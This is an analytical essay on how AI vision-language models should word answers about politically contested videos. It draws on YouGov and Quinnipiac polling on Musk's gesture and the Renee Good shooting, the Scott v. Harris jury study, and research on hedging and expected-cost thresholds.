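| Two independents | 0.28 |
| A Democrat and a Republican | 0.20 |

In a partisan split like this one, a person's party or political outlook largely predicts their answer. Independents also disagree with each other a great deal, but knowing that someone is an independent doesn't help much in guessing their answer.

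The most common answer overall was "a gesture from his heart", but fewer than one in five Democrats chose it. Its five-point lead is within the margin of error, which by a rough calculation is about eight points for a gap between two answers. A dataset that kept only the most common answer would record Musk's gesture as heartfelt, without showing that another answer was nearly as common or that answers differed by party.

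The most common answer also depends on the party makeup of the panel a developer hires. In a large panel split equally between Democrats and Republicans, these percentages would put "a gesture from his heart" ahead by 47% to about 37%. With six Democrats for every four Republicans, "a Nazi salute" would lead by one point.

YouGov had also asked for people's interpretation before playing the clip, and 32 per cent of the sample said it was a Nazi salute. That percentage counts the whole sample, including the 22 per cent who had heard nothing about the gesture and so were not asked the question. Among people who did answer, about 41 per cent chose "a Nazi salute". Comparing either figure with the 37 per cent recorded after the clip does not isolate the clip's effect, because different sets of people answered the two questions.

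The share of Republicans choosing "a gesture from his heart" rose from 36 to 76 per cent. Only 23 per cent of Republicans had skipped the first question, so at least 17 per cent of Republicans must have switched from another answer. Many probably came from "a wave", which fell from 12 per cent to 1, and "not sure", which fell from 17 to 8.

Hearing Musk say "My heart goes out to you" could explain the switch, since the answer nearly repeats his words. However, YouGov's published results describe a "15-second video of the gesture" without mentioning whether it had sound. This omission is serious because, if the clip was silent, people who hadn't followed the news were judging the movement without the best evidence for an innocent reading.

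The answer options also mix descriptions of the gesture's form, such as "a Roman salute", with statements closer to claims about intent, such as "a gesture from his heart". Someone who thought Musk had accidentally made the form of a Nazi salute while thanking the crowd could choose only one of the two answers that fit.

YouGov asked about intent only among people who had chosen "a Nazi salute". Of these, 49 per cent thought Musk did it on purpose to show support for Nazi views, 30 per cent thought he was joking or trying to provoke, and 4 per cent thought it was an accident. So only about 18 per cent of the whole sample both called it a Nazi salute and took it as support for Nazi views. A model that reports the 37 per cent who chose "a Nazi salute" as "people who think Musk was declaring himself a Nazi" would roughly double the true figure.

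Among Democrats, 69 per cent disapproved of the gesture and 65 per cent called it a Nazi salute. Among Republicans, both figures were 8 per cent, while half approved of the gesture and another 36 per cent neither approved nor disapproved. Disapproval and the label evidently go together, though the survey can't show which came first. People may have disapproved because they saw a Nazi salute, or they may have seen one because they already disliked Musk; 79 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of him.

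### Showing people the videos of the Good shooting

Opinion on the killing of Renee Good divided even more sharply. In Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026), a poll of 1,133 registered voters taken within days of the shooting, 77 per cent of Republicans called it justified and 92 per cent of Democrats called it not justified. In the same poll, 83 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats said they had seen a video of the shooting, so not having seen the footage can't explain the gap.

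The parties also disagreed about what had happened. In an Economist/YouGov poll conducted from 16 to 19 January (YouGov, 2026), 67 per cent of Republicans and 13 per cent of Democrats said that Good's car had made contact with an ICE agent. Fifty-three per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats said that she was trying to run an agent over.

That poll included an experiment in which YouGov invited a random half of the respondents to watch two brief videos of the shooting before answering questions about it. Of those invited, 90 per cent agreed. The table compares people who saw the videos with people who were not invited.

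| Statement about the shooting | Group | No invitation | Saw the videos | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow ICE orders | Democrats | 27% | 47% | 20 |
| | Independents | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Good did not threaten any agents | Republicans | 9% | 24% | 15 |
| | Independents | 46% | 60% | 14 |
| Good was not trying to run over the agent | Republicans | 14% | 23% | 9 |
| | Independents | 49% | 61% | 12 |
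| The shooting was not justified | Republicans | 16% | 24% | 8 |
| | Independents | 53% | 64% | 11 |

Democrats became more willing to accept a point against Good, and Republicans became more willing to accept points in her favour. This suggests that people don't interpret what they watch solely according to their party's position.

YouGov points out a flaw in the comparison. The group that saw the videos excludes everyone who declined to watch, while the other group still includes people who would have declined if asked. People willing to watch may have already held different views, in which case the videos don't explain all of the difference between the groups.

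To reduce the problem, YouGov looked only at people who had seen footage before the survey, 95 per cent of whom agreed to watch. In this group, the effect on Democrats' answers about orders shrank from 20 points to 12, while the effect on Republicans' answers about justification grew from 8 points to 13. Selection may therefore have exaggerated the first effect and hidden part of the second, although both changes could also be due to chance because the samples were smaller.

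The consent rates put a limit on how much the selection can explain. Among Republicans, 93 per cent agreed to watch. Let c be the percentage of such willing Republicans who would call the shooting not justified without seeing the videos, and r the same percentage among the unwilling. The group that received no invitation contains both, so

0.93c + 0.07r = 16

Since r must lie between 0 and 100, c lies between about 10 and 17. The videos' effect on willing Republicans is then between 7 and 14 points, whatever the unwilling ones thought. The same calculation for Democrats and the orders, where 89 per cent agreed, gives 17 to 29 points, so selection alone can't account for either result.

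Sampling error is a bigger worry for the smaller effects. YouGov's article doesn't give the size of each group, but if each half contained 250 Republicans, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 7 points, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The 20-point difference among Democrats is much less likely to be due to sampling error. YouGov could also have avoided the selection problem by comparing everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it didn't.

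Among both Republicans and independents, the videos had their smallest effect on views about whether the shooting was justified. This is plausible, since a viewer can see that Good drove off when agents wanted her to get out and still think that was no reason to shoot her. Among Democrats, the article reports a change in views on her obedience but no matching change in views on justification. However, the differences between the questions are small. The article may also cover only the questions on which opinion moved most, since it gives no experimental results for others, such as whether the car made contact.

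None of the items in the table simply describes what is visible. Whether Good followed orders depends on what the agents said and what she heard, and whether she was trying to run someone over is a question about her intent. Even so, the results suggest that a model can usefully point people to footage they have supposedly already seen, since they may have watched it only once, on a phone, with a caption that interpreted it for them. However, YouGov says the videos only "slightly" narrowed the gap between the parties.

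### What a model's designers can learn from a split

Designers who train or test a model on human labels should record the coders' politics and keep every answer. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* describes three ways to use that information: adjusting labels for the coder's identity, weighting coders to resemble the population, or modelling each group separately. For Musk's gesture, weighting would reproduce YouGov's overall result of 42 to 37, which still gives one answer a narrow lead. Modelling the groups separately would preserve the difference between the 65 per cent of Democrats and the 8 per cent of Republicans who saw a Nazi salute, and a model could then report that difference to a user who asks what people think.

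Designers should also ask coders about each kind of statement separately. For Musk's gesture, they could ask whether the right arm is straight, whether the palm faces down, whether the movement has the form of a Nazi salute, what he meant by it and whether it was wrong. If Democrats and Republicans agree on the first three questions but disagree on the fourth, the dispute is about intent, and the model can describe the form without much controversy. If they disagree about the palm, the designers need a better recording or clearer instructions. YouGov's single question can't distinguish between these cases.

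Measuring how far people disagree does not show who is right. Coders can agree because they share a mistake, and when opinion splits by party, either party may be right or both may be wrong. When two-thirds of Republicans and 13 per cent of Democrats say that a car touched a man, the number of people on each side has no bearing on whether it did, though a clearer recording might help settle the question.

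## Deciding whether disagreement is a reason to withhold a verdict

Even when a model has information about how sharply people disagree about a video, it still has to decide whether that disagreement is a reason to withhold an answer. Judges face a similar choice when one side in a lawsuit argues that a video settles the facts. The US Supreme Court faced it in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), and three law professors then tested the Court's reasoning by showing the video to about 1,350 Americans.

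### The car chase in *Scott v. Harris*

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 29 March 2001, police outside Atlanta, Georgia, clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He refused to pull over, and they chased him for about nine miles, sometimes at more than 85 miles per hour. Timothy Scott, an officer who had joined the chase without knowing why it started, ended it by ramming the back of Harris's car. The crash paralysed Harris from the neck down, and he sued Scott for using unreasonable force.

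Scott wanted to win without a trial, which a court can allow only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The appeals court refused. It read the evidence as showing that the roads were mostly empty and that Harris had stayed in control, slowed for turns and usually signalled.

The Supreme Court overturned that decision eight to one because of video from the police cars. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it showed Harris swerving around more than a dozen cars and running red lights, in "a Hollywood-style car chase of the most frightening sort". He concluded that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version. Justice Stephen Breyer had been inclined to side with Harris until he watched the tape. Instead of answering the dissent, the Court put the video on its website and said it would let the tape "speak for itself".

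Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the tape confirmed the appeals court's account. In a footnote reproduced in Simple Justice's *But What Would a Reasonable Scalia Think* (2008), he suggested that his colleagues had been frightened by flashes on the tape that were "merely the headlights of vehicles zooming by in the opposite lane". He also thought his colleagues would have been calmer if they had learned to drive when people routinely overtook on two-lane roads. Simple Justice pointed out that the majority's reasoning implies Stevens was unreasonable.

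### What viewers concluded from the tape

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, tested Scalia's claim on a random sample from a large online panel. Participants read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including that Scott knew the ramming could kill Harris. They then watched about six minutes of the chase, in colour and with sound, as if they were on the jury, and answered five questions.

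Most of them agreed with the Court. About 75 per cent thought the danger Harris posed justified the ramming, and 74 per cent thought he was more to blame than the police for the risk to the public. Opinion was more evenly split on whether the police should have chased him at all, and 45 per cent said the chase wasn't worth the danger.

Black participants, Democrats, liberals, people with lower incomes and people with egalitarian views were more likely to side with Harris. Race had the largest effect. Stevens's guess about age was wrong, since older people found Harris's driving just as dangerous as younger people did.

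Most of these traits made only a modest difference on their own, so Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how hypothetical people who combine several of them would answer. "Ron" is a wealthy, white, very conservative Republican from Arizona. "Linda" is a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania with a modest income, "Bernie" is a white left-wing professor from Vermont, and "Pat" is average in every respect.

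| Opinion after watching the tape | Ron | Pat | Bernie | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 88% | 75% | 67% |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 86% | 81% | 62% | 60% |
| The chase was worth the danger | 76% | 55% | 28% | 23% |
| The danger justified the ramming | 87% | 78% | 42% | 36% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 47% | 29% |

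(The row on whether the chase was worth the danger counts people who rejected the statement that it wasn't.)

Most people of each of the four types think Harris's driving was deadly. Ron and Linda are 26 points apart on each question about danger, but 51 to 65 points apart on blame and on what the police should have done. None of the five questions was about a visible detail, such as whether Harris ran a red light. The study therefore shows that people draw different conclusions from the same tape, but it doesn't show that they see different things on it.

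Ron and Linda are also extreme cases. Together, the traits accounted for only 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in answers, depending on the question. Party seems to matter much more for Musk's gesture, where it largely predicted which label people chose.

### Why a judge might hesitate

Kahan and colleagues believe that people unconsciously fit facts to the values of the groups they belong to. People notice this readily in their opponents but rarely in themselves, which psychologists call naive realism. So a judge who finds a video's meaning obvious can't treat that as proof that the video is clear, because people on the other side find the opposite conclusion just as obvious.

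Kahan and colleagues propose a mental double check. Before ruling that no reasonable juror could disagree, the judge should try to picture the jurors who would. If only a few scattered individuals come to mind, the judge can go ahead. If the dissenters would share a recognisable identity, the judge should "stop and think hard" about whether ruling this way would mean telling that group that its view of the world doesn't count. They expect this to affect few cases. In one of their examples, a video shows a customer tripping over his own untied shoelace rather than a raised board in a shop floor, and the judge can say so, because no social group has a stake in what caused the fall.

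They are mainly concerned with whether the public accepts the law. According to Marquette University Law School's *What Do Reasonable Jurors Get to Decide After Scott v. Harris?* (2008), they argue that the Court harmed the justice system's legitimacy by concluding that all reasonable people would view the tape the same way. They don't argue that Harris should have won. A jury might well have found for Scott after hearing the arguments, and they accept that the Court could have ruled for him on other grounds, such as the need for uniform rules on police chases.

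This argument applies only partly to a vision-language model. A chatbot's answer binds nobody, so a user who disagrees with it loses much less than Harris did, and no jury can take over if the model declines to answer. But the warning about obviousness applies fully. A model may give a confident answer about a video because of press coverage in its training data, and the answer may not show this.

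### Football, protests and police videos

Research on how loyalty affects what people report seeing goes back to *They Saw a Game*, a 1954 paper by Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril. Dartmouth and Princeton had played a rough football game in 1951 that left players on both sides injured. The psychologists showed students at both universities the same film of the game and asked them to note every infraction. Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by Dartmouth's team and 4.2 by their own. Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.3 by their own team and 4.4 by Princeton's.

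The two groups almost agreed about Princeton's players but disagreed about Dartmouth's. We can't tell from the averages whether Princeton students imagined infractions or Dartmouth students overlooked them. A neutral referee with the film could have settled many of the disputed plays, because an infraction is an act label defined by a rulebook. Hastorf and Cantril therefore went too far in concluding that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe.

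The football study also couldn't separate loyalty from the other differences between the two universities. Kahan and four colleagues solved this problem in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2014) excerpts that paper to explain "cognitive illiberalism", the researchers' term for failing to notice how values shape views of fact. In the experiment, everyone watched the same footage of a demonstration that police had broken up. Half the participants believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers.

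Participants with opposing values who had been told the same story about the protest's cause disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Participants with similar values also disagreed if they had been told different stories. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the supposed cause must have produced this second disagreement. This is the best evidence that political outlook can affect answers about what happened, as well as opinions about whether it was right. Still, "obstructed" and "threatened" have vague boundaries, so two people can see a protester step in front of a pedestrian and disagree about whether that amounts to blocking the way.

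Sommers, in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016), used real footage of police encounters. Her first study found that people's existing attitudes to the police affected how they interpreted it. In the second, participants learned about an altercation between an officer and a citizen from a video, from the two men's competing accounts, from a neutral account, or from the officer's account alone. Attitudes to the police affected judgements of the officer in all four groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. The video may have reduced the bias by an amount too small for the study to detect, but it clearly didn't remove it.

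Watching the video also made people who identified strongly with the police more confident in their judgements, but not people who identified weakly with them. A user who writes "I've watched it ten times and it's obvious" therefore gives a model little evidence that the video is clear.

Sommers deliberately left out cases in which a video exposes a lie. In April 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, shot a fleeing motorist named Walter Scott. Slager said he had felt threatened and that Scott had taken his Taser. A passer-by's video then showed Slager firing from 15 to 20 feet away as Scott ran from him. Fellow officers did not defend Slager as they often do, and prosecutors quickly charged him with murder. Her findings therefore apply to ambiguous encounters, and a model shouldn't conclude from them that video can never settle a dispute.

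Other experiments, such as those by Korva and colleagues on camera angles and by Roush and colleagues on counting parked cars, have found weaker or less consistent effects. Political outlook seems to matter most when the footage is ambiguous and the question calls for interpretation.

### Three objections to deferring to a group

One objection is that a group can be more likely to dissent even when most of its members agree with everyone else. In the *Scott* study, Democrats on average agreed that the danger justified the ramming (4.07 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral), as did liberals (4.01). Black participants averaged 3.51, almost exactly neutral. A model that described the ramming as something Democrats condemn would be wrong about the average Democrat. Combining traits does produce groups with a majority against the ramming, such as people like Linda, but a developer who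 combines enough traits can find a dissenting group for almost any question.

Another objection is that the dispute may be about law or values instead of the video. Orin Kerr argued this in 2008 on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. He had been co-counsel for Scott, as he disclosed in *Summary of the Opinions in Scott v. Harris* (2007). Scalia's rule depends on whether a dangerous high-speed chase threatened the lives of bystanders. Kahan and colleagues never asked participants that question. The closest they came was asking about a "great" or "serious" risk of death, which is a higher bar, and most participants of every type still agreed there was one. Participants split widely over fault and whether the chase was worth it, which a jury applying Scalia's rule would not have to decide.

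Kahan and colleagues replied that Scalia had defended his rule by claiming there was only one reasonable way to balance the risks. They wanted to know whether ordinary people balanced them the same way. In *More on Scott v. Harris*, Kerr answered that they were mixing two arguments, one about being aware of bias when interpreting evidence and the other about what the Constitution should require of the police.

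Kerr had an interest in defending the ruling, and two justices who voted with the majority, Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, denied that it set a mechanical rule. That gives Kahan and colleagues some support on the law. But a model doesn't need to settle what the Constitution requires, and Kerr's distinction is useful either way. Two people who agree that Harris ran red lights, and that someone could have died, can still disagree about how much danger the police should accept to catch a speeding driver. Their disagreement is a reason for the model to withhold judgement about the police, but it should still say clearly that Harris ran the red lights. Kerr's objection can't explain everything, because in the protest experiment, what people were told the protest was about also changed their answers about obstruction and threats.

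The most important objection for a model is that deference rewards bad faith. The double check gives weight to dissenters who form a recognisable group, so it favours organised people and ignores a lone viewer who notices an important detail. A party whose leaders repeat a falsehood for a week can make the model hedge, and so can a government that denies a massacre. Requiring sincerity doesn't solve this, because a successful campaign produces sincere believers, and a model can't question them anyway.

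Numbers also carry less information than they seem to. Suppose that 90 per cent of a party's supporters would say an officer acted in self-defence if he had, and 85 per cent would say so if he hadn't. Hearing one of them say it multiplies the odds of self-defence by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. A thousand more supporters add very little if they all get their opinion from the same source. Answers that go against a party's interest tell a model more. If only 20 per cent of the opposing party's supporters would say "self-defence" when it was true and 5 per cent when it was false, one such answer would multiply the odds by four. (These percentages are invented.)

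### When disagreement counts towards hedging

A better rule for models looks at the disagreement itself and ignores the size and organisation of the groups behind it. Disagreement counts towards hedging when it meets three conditions:

- It survives viewing the full recording.
- It concerns something that the recording leaves open.
- People hold their views for reasons that they can state.

The full recording means the best available version, at normal speed, with sound and from every angle, including the moments before and after the act. This condition excludes disputes that exist only because people have seen a cropped still or a misleading caption. The strongest evidence that a dispute persists after viewing comes from asking people who have just watched the recording, as YouGov did with Musk's gesture. If nobody has done that, a model can check whether the people defending each reading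 address the whole recording or keep returning to one frame. Persistent disagreement isn't enough by itself to justify withholding a verdict, because biases can also persist after viewing, as Sommers found.

A model can decide whether a recording settles a claim by comparing what the recording would show if the claim were true with what it would show if the claim were false. If Slager's account had been accurate, the video would not have shown a man running away from him at that distance, so it rules the account out, however many people believe it. Musk's clip would look much the same whether he was thanking the crowd or provoking his critics, so it leaves his intent open. Other evidence may still settle a question that a video can't. Interviews and background checks did so for the Army-Navy hand signs, and a model that knows about such evidence should use it.

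Some questions remain open because people value different things. More footage could not settle how much danger the police should accept to stop a speeding driver, for example. Disagreement of this kind can justify withholding a judgement even when everyone accepts the same facts.

The condition about reasons resembles the New Jersey court's requirement in *Watson* that a dispute over a video be reasonable. A reason has to refer to something in the recording, the circumstances, the meaning of a word or a value at stake. "Harris slowed for turns" qualifies, but "the media always lies about him" doesn't, because it could be said about any recording of the same man. It doesn't have to be convincing or popular. Stevens was outvoted eight to one, but he gave reasons that anyone could check against the tape.

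Experience can also supply reasons. Kahan and colleagues expected Black participants to be more critical of the police partly because they were more likely to have had bad encounters with officers or to know people who had. Such experience is relevant to whether the police tend to escalate a situation and why an innocent person might flee, but not to the colour of a traffic light.

When an identifiable group rejects a reading that seems obvious, the model should double-check by looking for the group's reasons before deciding that there are none, since they may be rare in the text it learned from. A good reason counts towards hedging. If the model finds only repetition of the claim, it should answer as it would have without the dissent, however large the group is.

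Two readings can meet the three conditions without being equally likely. The dispute over whether Harris put the public at great risk meets them, because the tape can't show how close he came to killing someone, and Stevens and the appeals court gave reasons for doubt. But the speed, the overtaking and the red lights are strong evidence of danger. A model could reasonably say that Harris's driving was very dangerous and mention the best reason for thinking otherwise.

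### Three claims about the shooting of Renee Good

The synchronised footage rules out the claim that she ran over the officer, Jonathan Ross. A model should say that the claim is false, even though most Republicans in YouGov's poll believed that the car had touched an agent. Contact is a different and much weaker claim, which the footage leaves in some doubt. A model asked about contact should explain what each camera shows, but it shouldn't treat that doubt as a reason to withhold a verdict on whether she ran Ross over.

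**"She meant to hit him."** This is a claim about her intent, which the recordings don't settle, and people in YouGov's experiment still disagreed about it after watching the videos. People who believe it can point out that she drove off when agents wanted her out of the car, and that the car moved towards Ross while he was in front of it. People who don't believe it can point out that she had turned the wheel towards the passenger side, while Ross was near the front on the driver's side.

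The disagreement meets all three conditions, so a model shouldn't claim to know her intent. But the evidence isn't balanced. A driver would probably be more likely to steer away from Ross if she were trying to escape past him than if she were trying to hit him. The car's movement towards him fits both explanations, since he was standing in front of it when she set off. A model should say that the footage doesn't establish an intention to hit him and that the steering is evidence against one, rather than report only that people disagree.

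**"The shooting was justified."** Disagreement about this also meets the conditions, and more of it would remain even if all the facts were known. The answer depends on what Ross reasonably believed and on how much risk an officer should accept before firing at a driver. A model has good reason to withhold its own judgement here, but it can still say which facts a judgement has to fit. For example, someone who thinks the car's approach justified the first shot needs a further reason to justify the shots that Ross fired from the side, according to The Washington Post's analysis. If a court rules on the shooting, a model should report the ruling and the legal standard the court applied. The ruling could settle whether Ross broke the law, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether he should have fired.

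## Choosing the words: when to commit and when to hedge

Once a model has worked out which claims about a video are settled and which remain open, it needs a way to word its answer. A developer could give it one of four simple policies: describe only what is visible, report both readings, repeat the majority's reading, or state the model's own best estimate. Each policy works for some kinds of statement and fails badly for others.

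### Four simple policies

Describing only what is visible suits users who want to judge for themselves, and it keeps the model close to what a narrator may tell a jury. Its main failure is that it leaves the question unanswered, since someone who asks whether Musk gave a Nazi salute already knows that he raised his arm. A description can also contain a bias that the model doesn't detect. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared answers to neutral prompts with answers to prompts that mentioned disability. In one example, a model interpreted a woman's controlled posture as a "compensatory strategy" for poor eyesight, although nothing in the picture suggested that her eyesight was poor. A prompt that mentions Nazis could presumably change the description of a raised arm in the same way.

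Reporting both readings works best for judgements. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the trade-offs. On average, approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 per cent between the two sides, and was less than 10 per cent lower than approval of answers that took the rater's side. But the researchers chose questions about values and left out purely factual disputes, where reporting both readings fails. For example, an answer about the shooting of Renee Good that gives equal space to "she ran him over" and "she didn't" misleads people, because the footage contradicts one of those claims.

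A majority is good evidence of what a gesture conventionally means, because convention depends on how most people in a community understand it, but it is poor evidence of what one man was doing. In YouGov's survey, a slightly more Democratic sample would have reversed the order of the top two answers, and a model that followed the majority would then have changed its answer even though the clip was the same.

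The model's best estimate is the most useful answer for someone who wants a verdict, provided the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, 75 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A user therefore can't treat a model's confident tone about Musk's gesture as a sign that it is right.

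### A standard for each kind of statement

An answer about a contested image usually contains several kinds of statement, so a separate rule for each kind works better than a single policy for the whole answer.

| Kind of statement | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible description | Commit. | "He extended his right arm out and up, twice." |
| Act label | Use it when the form matches a known convention, and say that the label concerns form. | "The movement has the form of a Nazi salute." |
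| Intent claim | Give the evidence, and say which way it leans and how strongly. | "Her wheels were turned away from him, which is evidence that she wasn't trying to hit him." |
| Judgement | Attribute it to the people who make it. | "The mayor called the shooting reckless." |

If the recording contradicts a claim, the model should say that the claim is false, whoever makes it and however many people believe it. This rule overrides the ones above. For example, on the day of the Minneapolis shooting, President Trump said that Good "viciously ran over" the officer. Closer footage contradicts that statement, as FactCheck.org explained in *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*.

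The rule on act labels works only for labels that name the form of an act. "Murder", "self-defence" and "domestic terrorism" imply a purpose or a verdict. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that Good had been "murdered", while Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called Good's driving "an act of domestic terrorism". Federal law defines domestic terrorism partly by an apparent aim, such as intimidating civilians or influencing the government, so the way someone steers a car cannot by itself make the act terrorism. The Brennan Center's *Labeling Renee Good a "Domestic Terrorist" Distorts the Law* (2026) criticised Noem's use of the term. A model should attribute all of these labels to the people who use them, including those used by the government's critics.

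A model can list the evidence about what Ross may have believed, but it should never narrate his thoughts, however plausible the account. An immigration agent gave ChatGPT images to help write a report on a use of force, and Fortune (2025) quoted Ian Adams, a policing expert, on why this was dangerous. Adams said such a report has to contain "the specific thoughts of that specific officer", and that asking a chatbot to supply them amounts to begging it to make up facts.

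*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 argument that many categories have vague edges, and that some hedges tell the listener how well a thing fits its category. Other hedges show how committed the speaker is to a statement. "It was a sort of salute" is about the category, while "it was probably a salute" is about the evidence. Calling Musk's gesture "possibly a Nazi salute" could express either kind of doubt, so a model should attach the hedge to whatever is in doubt: "The form is close to a Nazi salute. What he meant by it is uncertain."

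### How people respond to a hedge

Experimental evidence supports being that specific. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells a vision-language model which piece to place but can't see which one it picks. They asked whether the model had chosen correctly. With the model's original messages, such as a bare confirmation that it had placed the piece, people accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all.

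The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message and hedged the moves they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36 per cent, while people still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. But when the model's own uncertainty determined which moves to hedge, the hedges were often misplaced. People deferred to them without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. They also describe an earlier experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made people less trusting of answers but no more accurate.

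A puzzle piece is either right or wrong, and nobody has a political stake in it, so the numbers won't carry over to the Musk case, but the mechanism probably will. A precise description gives people something to check, and a hedge helps only if it shows which part of the description is least certain. If a model adds "interpretations vary" to every sentence, the user can't tell which part that is.

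This is also why a model should show how strongly the evidence on intent leans by describing that evidence. If it says "The hand on his chest and his words fit a gesture of thanks, while the stiff arm doesn't", readers can check that against the clip. "I'm 60 per cent sure he was thanking the crowd" sounds precise, but the model producing that number is poor at recognising its own mistakes.

Models will need to learn to state their assumptions. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify what they referred to. Of the 471 answers that models attempted anyway, only 27 first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. "Is that a Nazi salute?" is this kind of question, because the user may be asking about the gesture's form or the intent behind it.

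### What a wrong answer costs

Sometimes a model has to choose one answer. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, C₁ the cost of wrongly accusing someone and C₂ the cost of wrongly clearing them. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C₁, and clearing has an expected cost of p · C₂. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) · C₁ < p · C₂, which is the same as p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

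If a wrong accusation does three times as much harm as a wrong clearance, the threshold for accusing is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the harms are equal, it is 0.5. At 0.75, accusing and clearing do the same expected harm. In 100 clips where each accusation has a 75 per cent chance of being true, accusing everyone would wrong about 25 people at three units of harm each, and clearing everyone would make about 75 errors at one unit each, so both total about 75 units.

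Suppose two developers agree about what a clip shows and both put p at 0.6. If one considers a false accusation and a wrongful clearing equally bad, that developer will build a model that accuses. The other, who considers a false accusation three times as bad, will build a model that clears.

The formula assumes that the model must either accuse or clear. If it can also hedge, with a loss H, it should accuse when p is above 1 − H/C₁, clear when p is below H/C₂, and hedge in between. With C₁ = 3, C₂ = 1 and H = 0.5, it accuses above 0.83 and clears below 0.5. If H is 0.75 or more, hedging is never the best option. H includes both the user's annoyance at not getting an answer and the suspicion that a vague reply leaves on the person in the picture.

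Somebody has to set these penalties, and every candidate has a reason to set them badly. Users could lower C₁, the penalty for a wrong accusation, to zero and get an accusation against a teacher on demand, and the teacher isn't in the conversation to object. The person in the picture would set C₁ so high that a model could never criticise anyone powerful. Governments are often a party to the dispute, as in the Good shooting. Developers, the obvious choice, can also have a conflict of interest. Musk's company xAI builds Grok, so for his gesture it would be setting the penalty for wrongly accusing its owner.

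Defamation law offers a starting point. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to show that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove less. That suggests a higher C₁ for private people, who also have less chance of being heard if they deny the accusation. But the law is an incomplete guide, because it generally doesn't treat false statements about the dead as defamation. "He shot her without cause" could defame Jonathan Ross, while "she tried to kill him" can't defame Renee Good, although her family would have to live with it. Either answer accuses a real person, so the costs in that case should be much closer to equal than they are for a gesture.

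The least bad option is probably for developers to publish, before a dispute arises, how many times worse they consider a wrong claim than an unnecessary hedge. They would set one ratio for public figures and a higher one for private people, and apply the same ratios to every party. Users could ask for more caution but not less.

Identifying a stranger needs the highest threshold. After the Minneapolis shooting, people used Grok to "unmask" Ross in a still from a bystander's video. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) cites experts who say AI can't do this. The model invents the hidden part of the face, and the result may resemble somebody who was nowhere near Minneapolis. Little is lost if a model declines, so C₂ is small and the threshold is close to 1.

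### The answer that Katie Miller called "dangerously woke"

On 8 January 2026, the day after Good died, a user on X shared screenshots of an exchange with ChatGPT about the shooting. ChatGPT wrote that ICE agents had "escalated a chaotic stop" and "gave conflicting commands", then "fired as the woman tried to leave". It added that the agent "who pulled the trigger" was responsible.

Katie Miller, a podcaster and former Trump aide married to White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, responded that ChatGPT was "dangerously woke". According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Goon Rages at 'Woke' ChatGPT Take on Mom's Slaying* (2026), she claimed that ChatGPT had misrepresented the sequence of events and recommended xAI as "the only truth-seeking AI". Fortune (2025) reported that she was emailing reporters from an xAI address in July 2025. The Daily Beast's *Katie Miller's Bombshell Million-Dollar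 Secret Exposed* later relayed a Washington Post finding that she held a stake in xAI worth more than $1 million, which she hadn't disclosed in nearly 500 posts attacking rival models. Her stake is a good reason to check her criticism, but it doesn't make her wrong.

| ChatGPT's phrase | Kind of statement | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on available video and reporting" | A claim about sources | Say which statements come from video and which from reporting. |
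| "escalated" | Judgement | Attribute it, or describe what the agents did. |
| "a chaotic stop" | Act label with a judgement attached | Drop "chaotic" and describe the scene. |
| "gave conflicting commands" | Act label | Attribute it to the witnesses who reported the commands. |
| "fired" | Act label | Keep it. Nobody disputes it. |
| "as the woman tried to leave" | Intent claim | Give the evidence, such as the direction of the wheels. |
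| Responsibility lies with the agent | Judgement | Attribute it. If it only means that he fired the shots, say that. |

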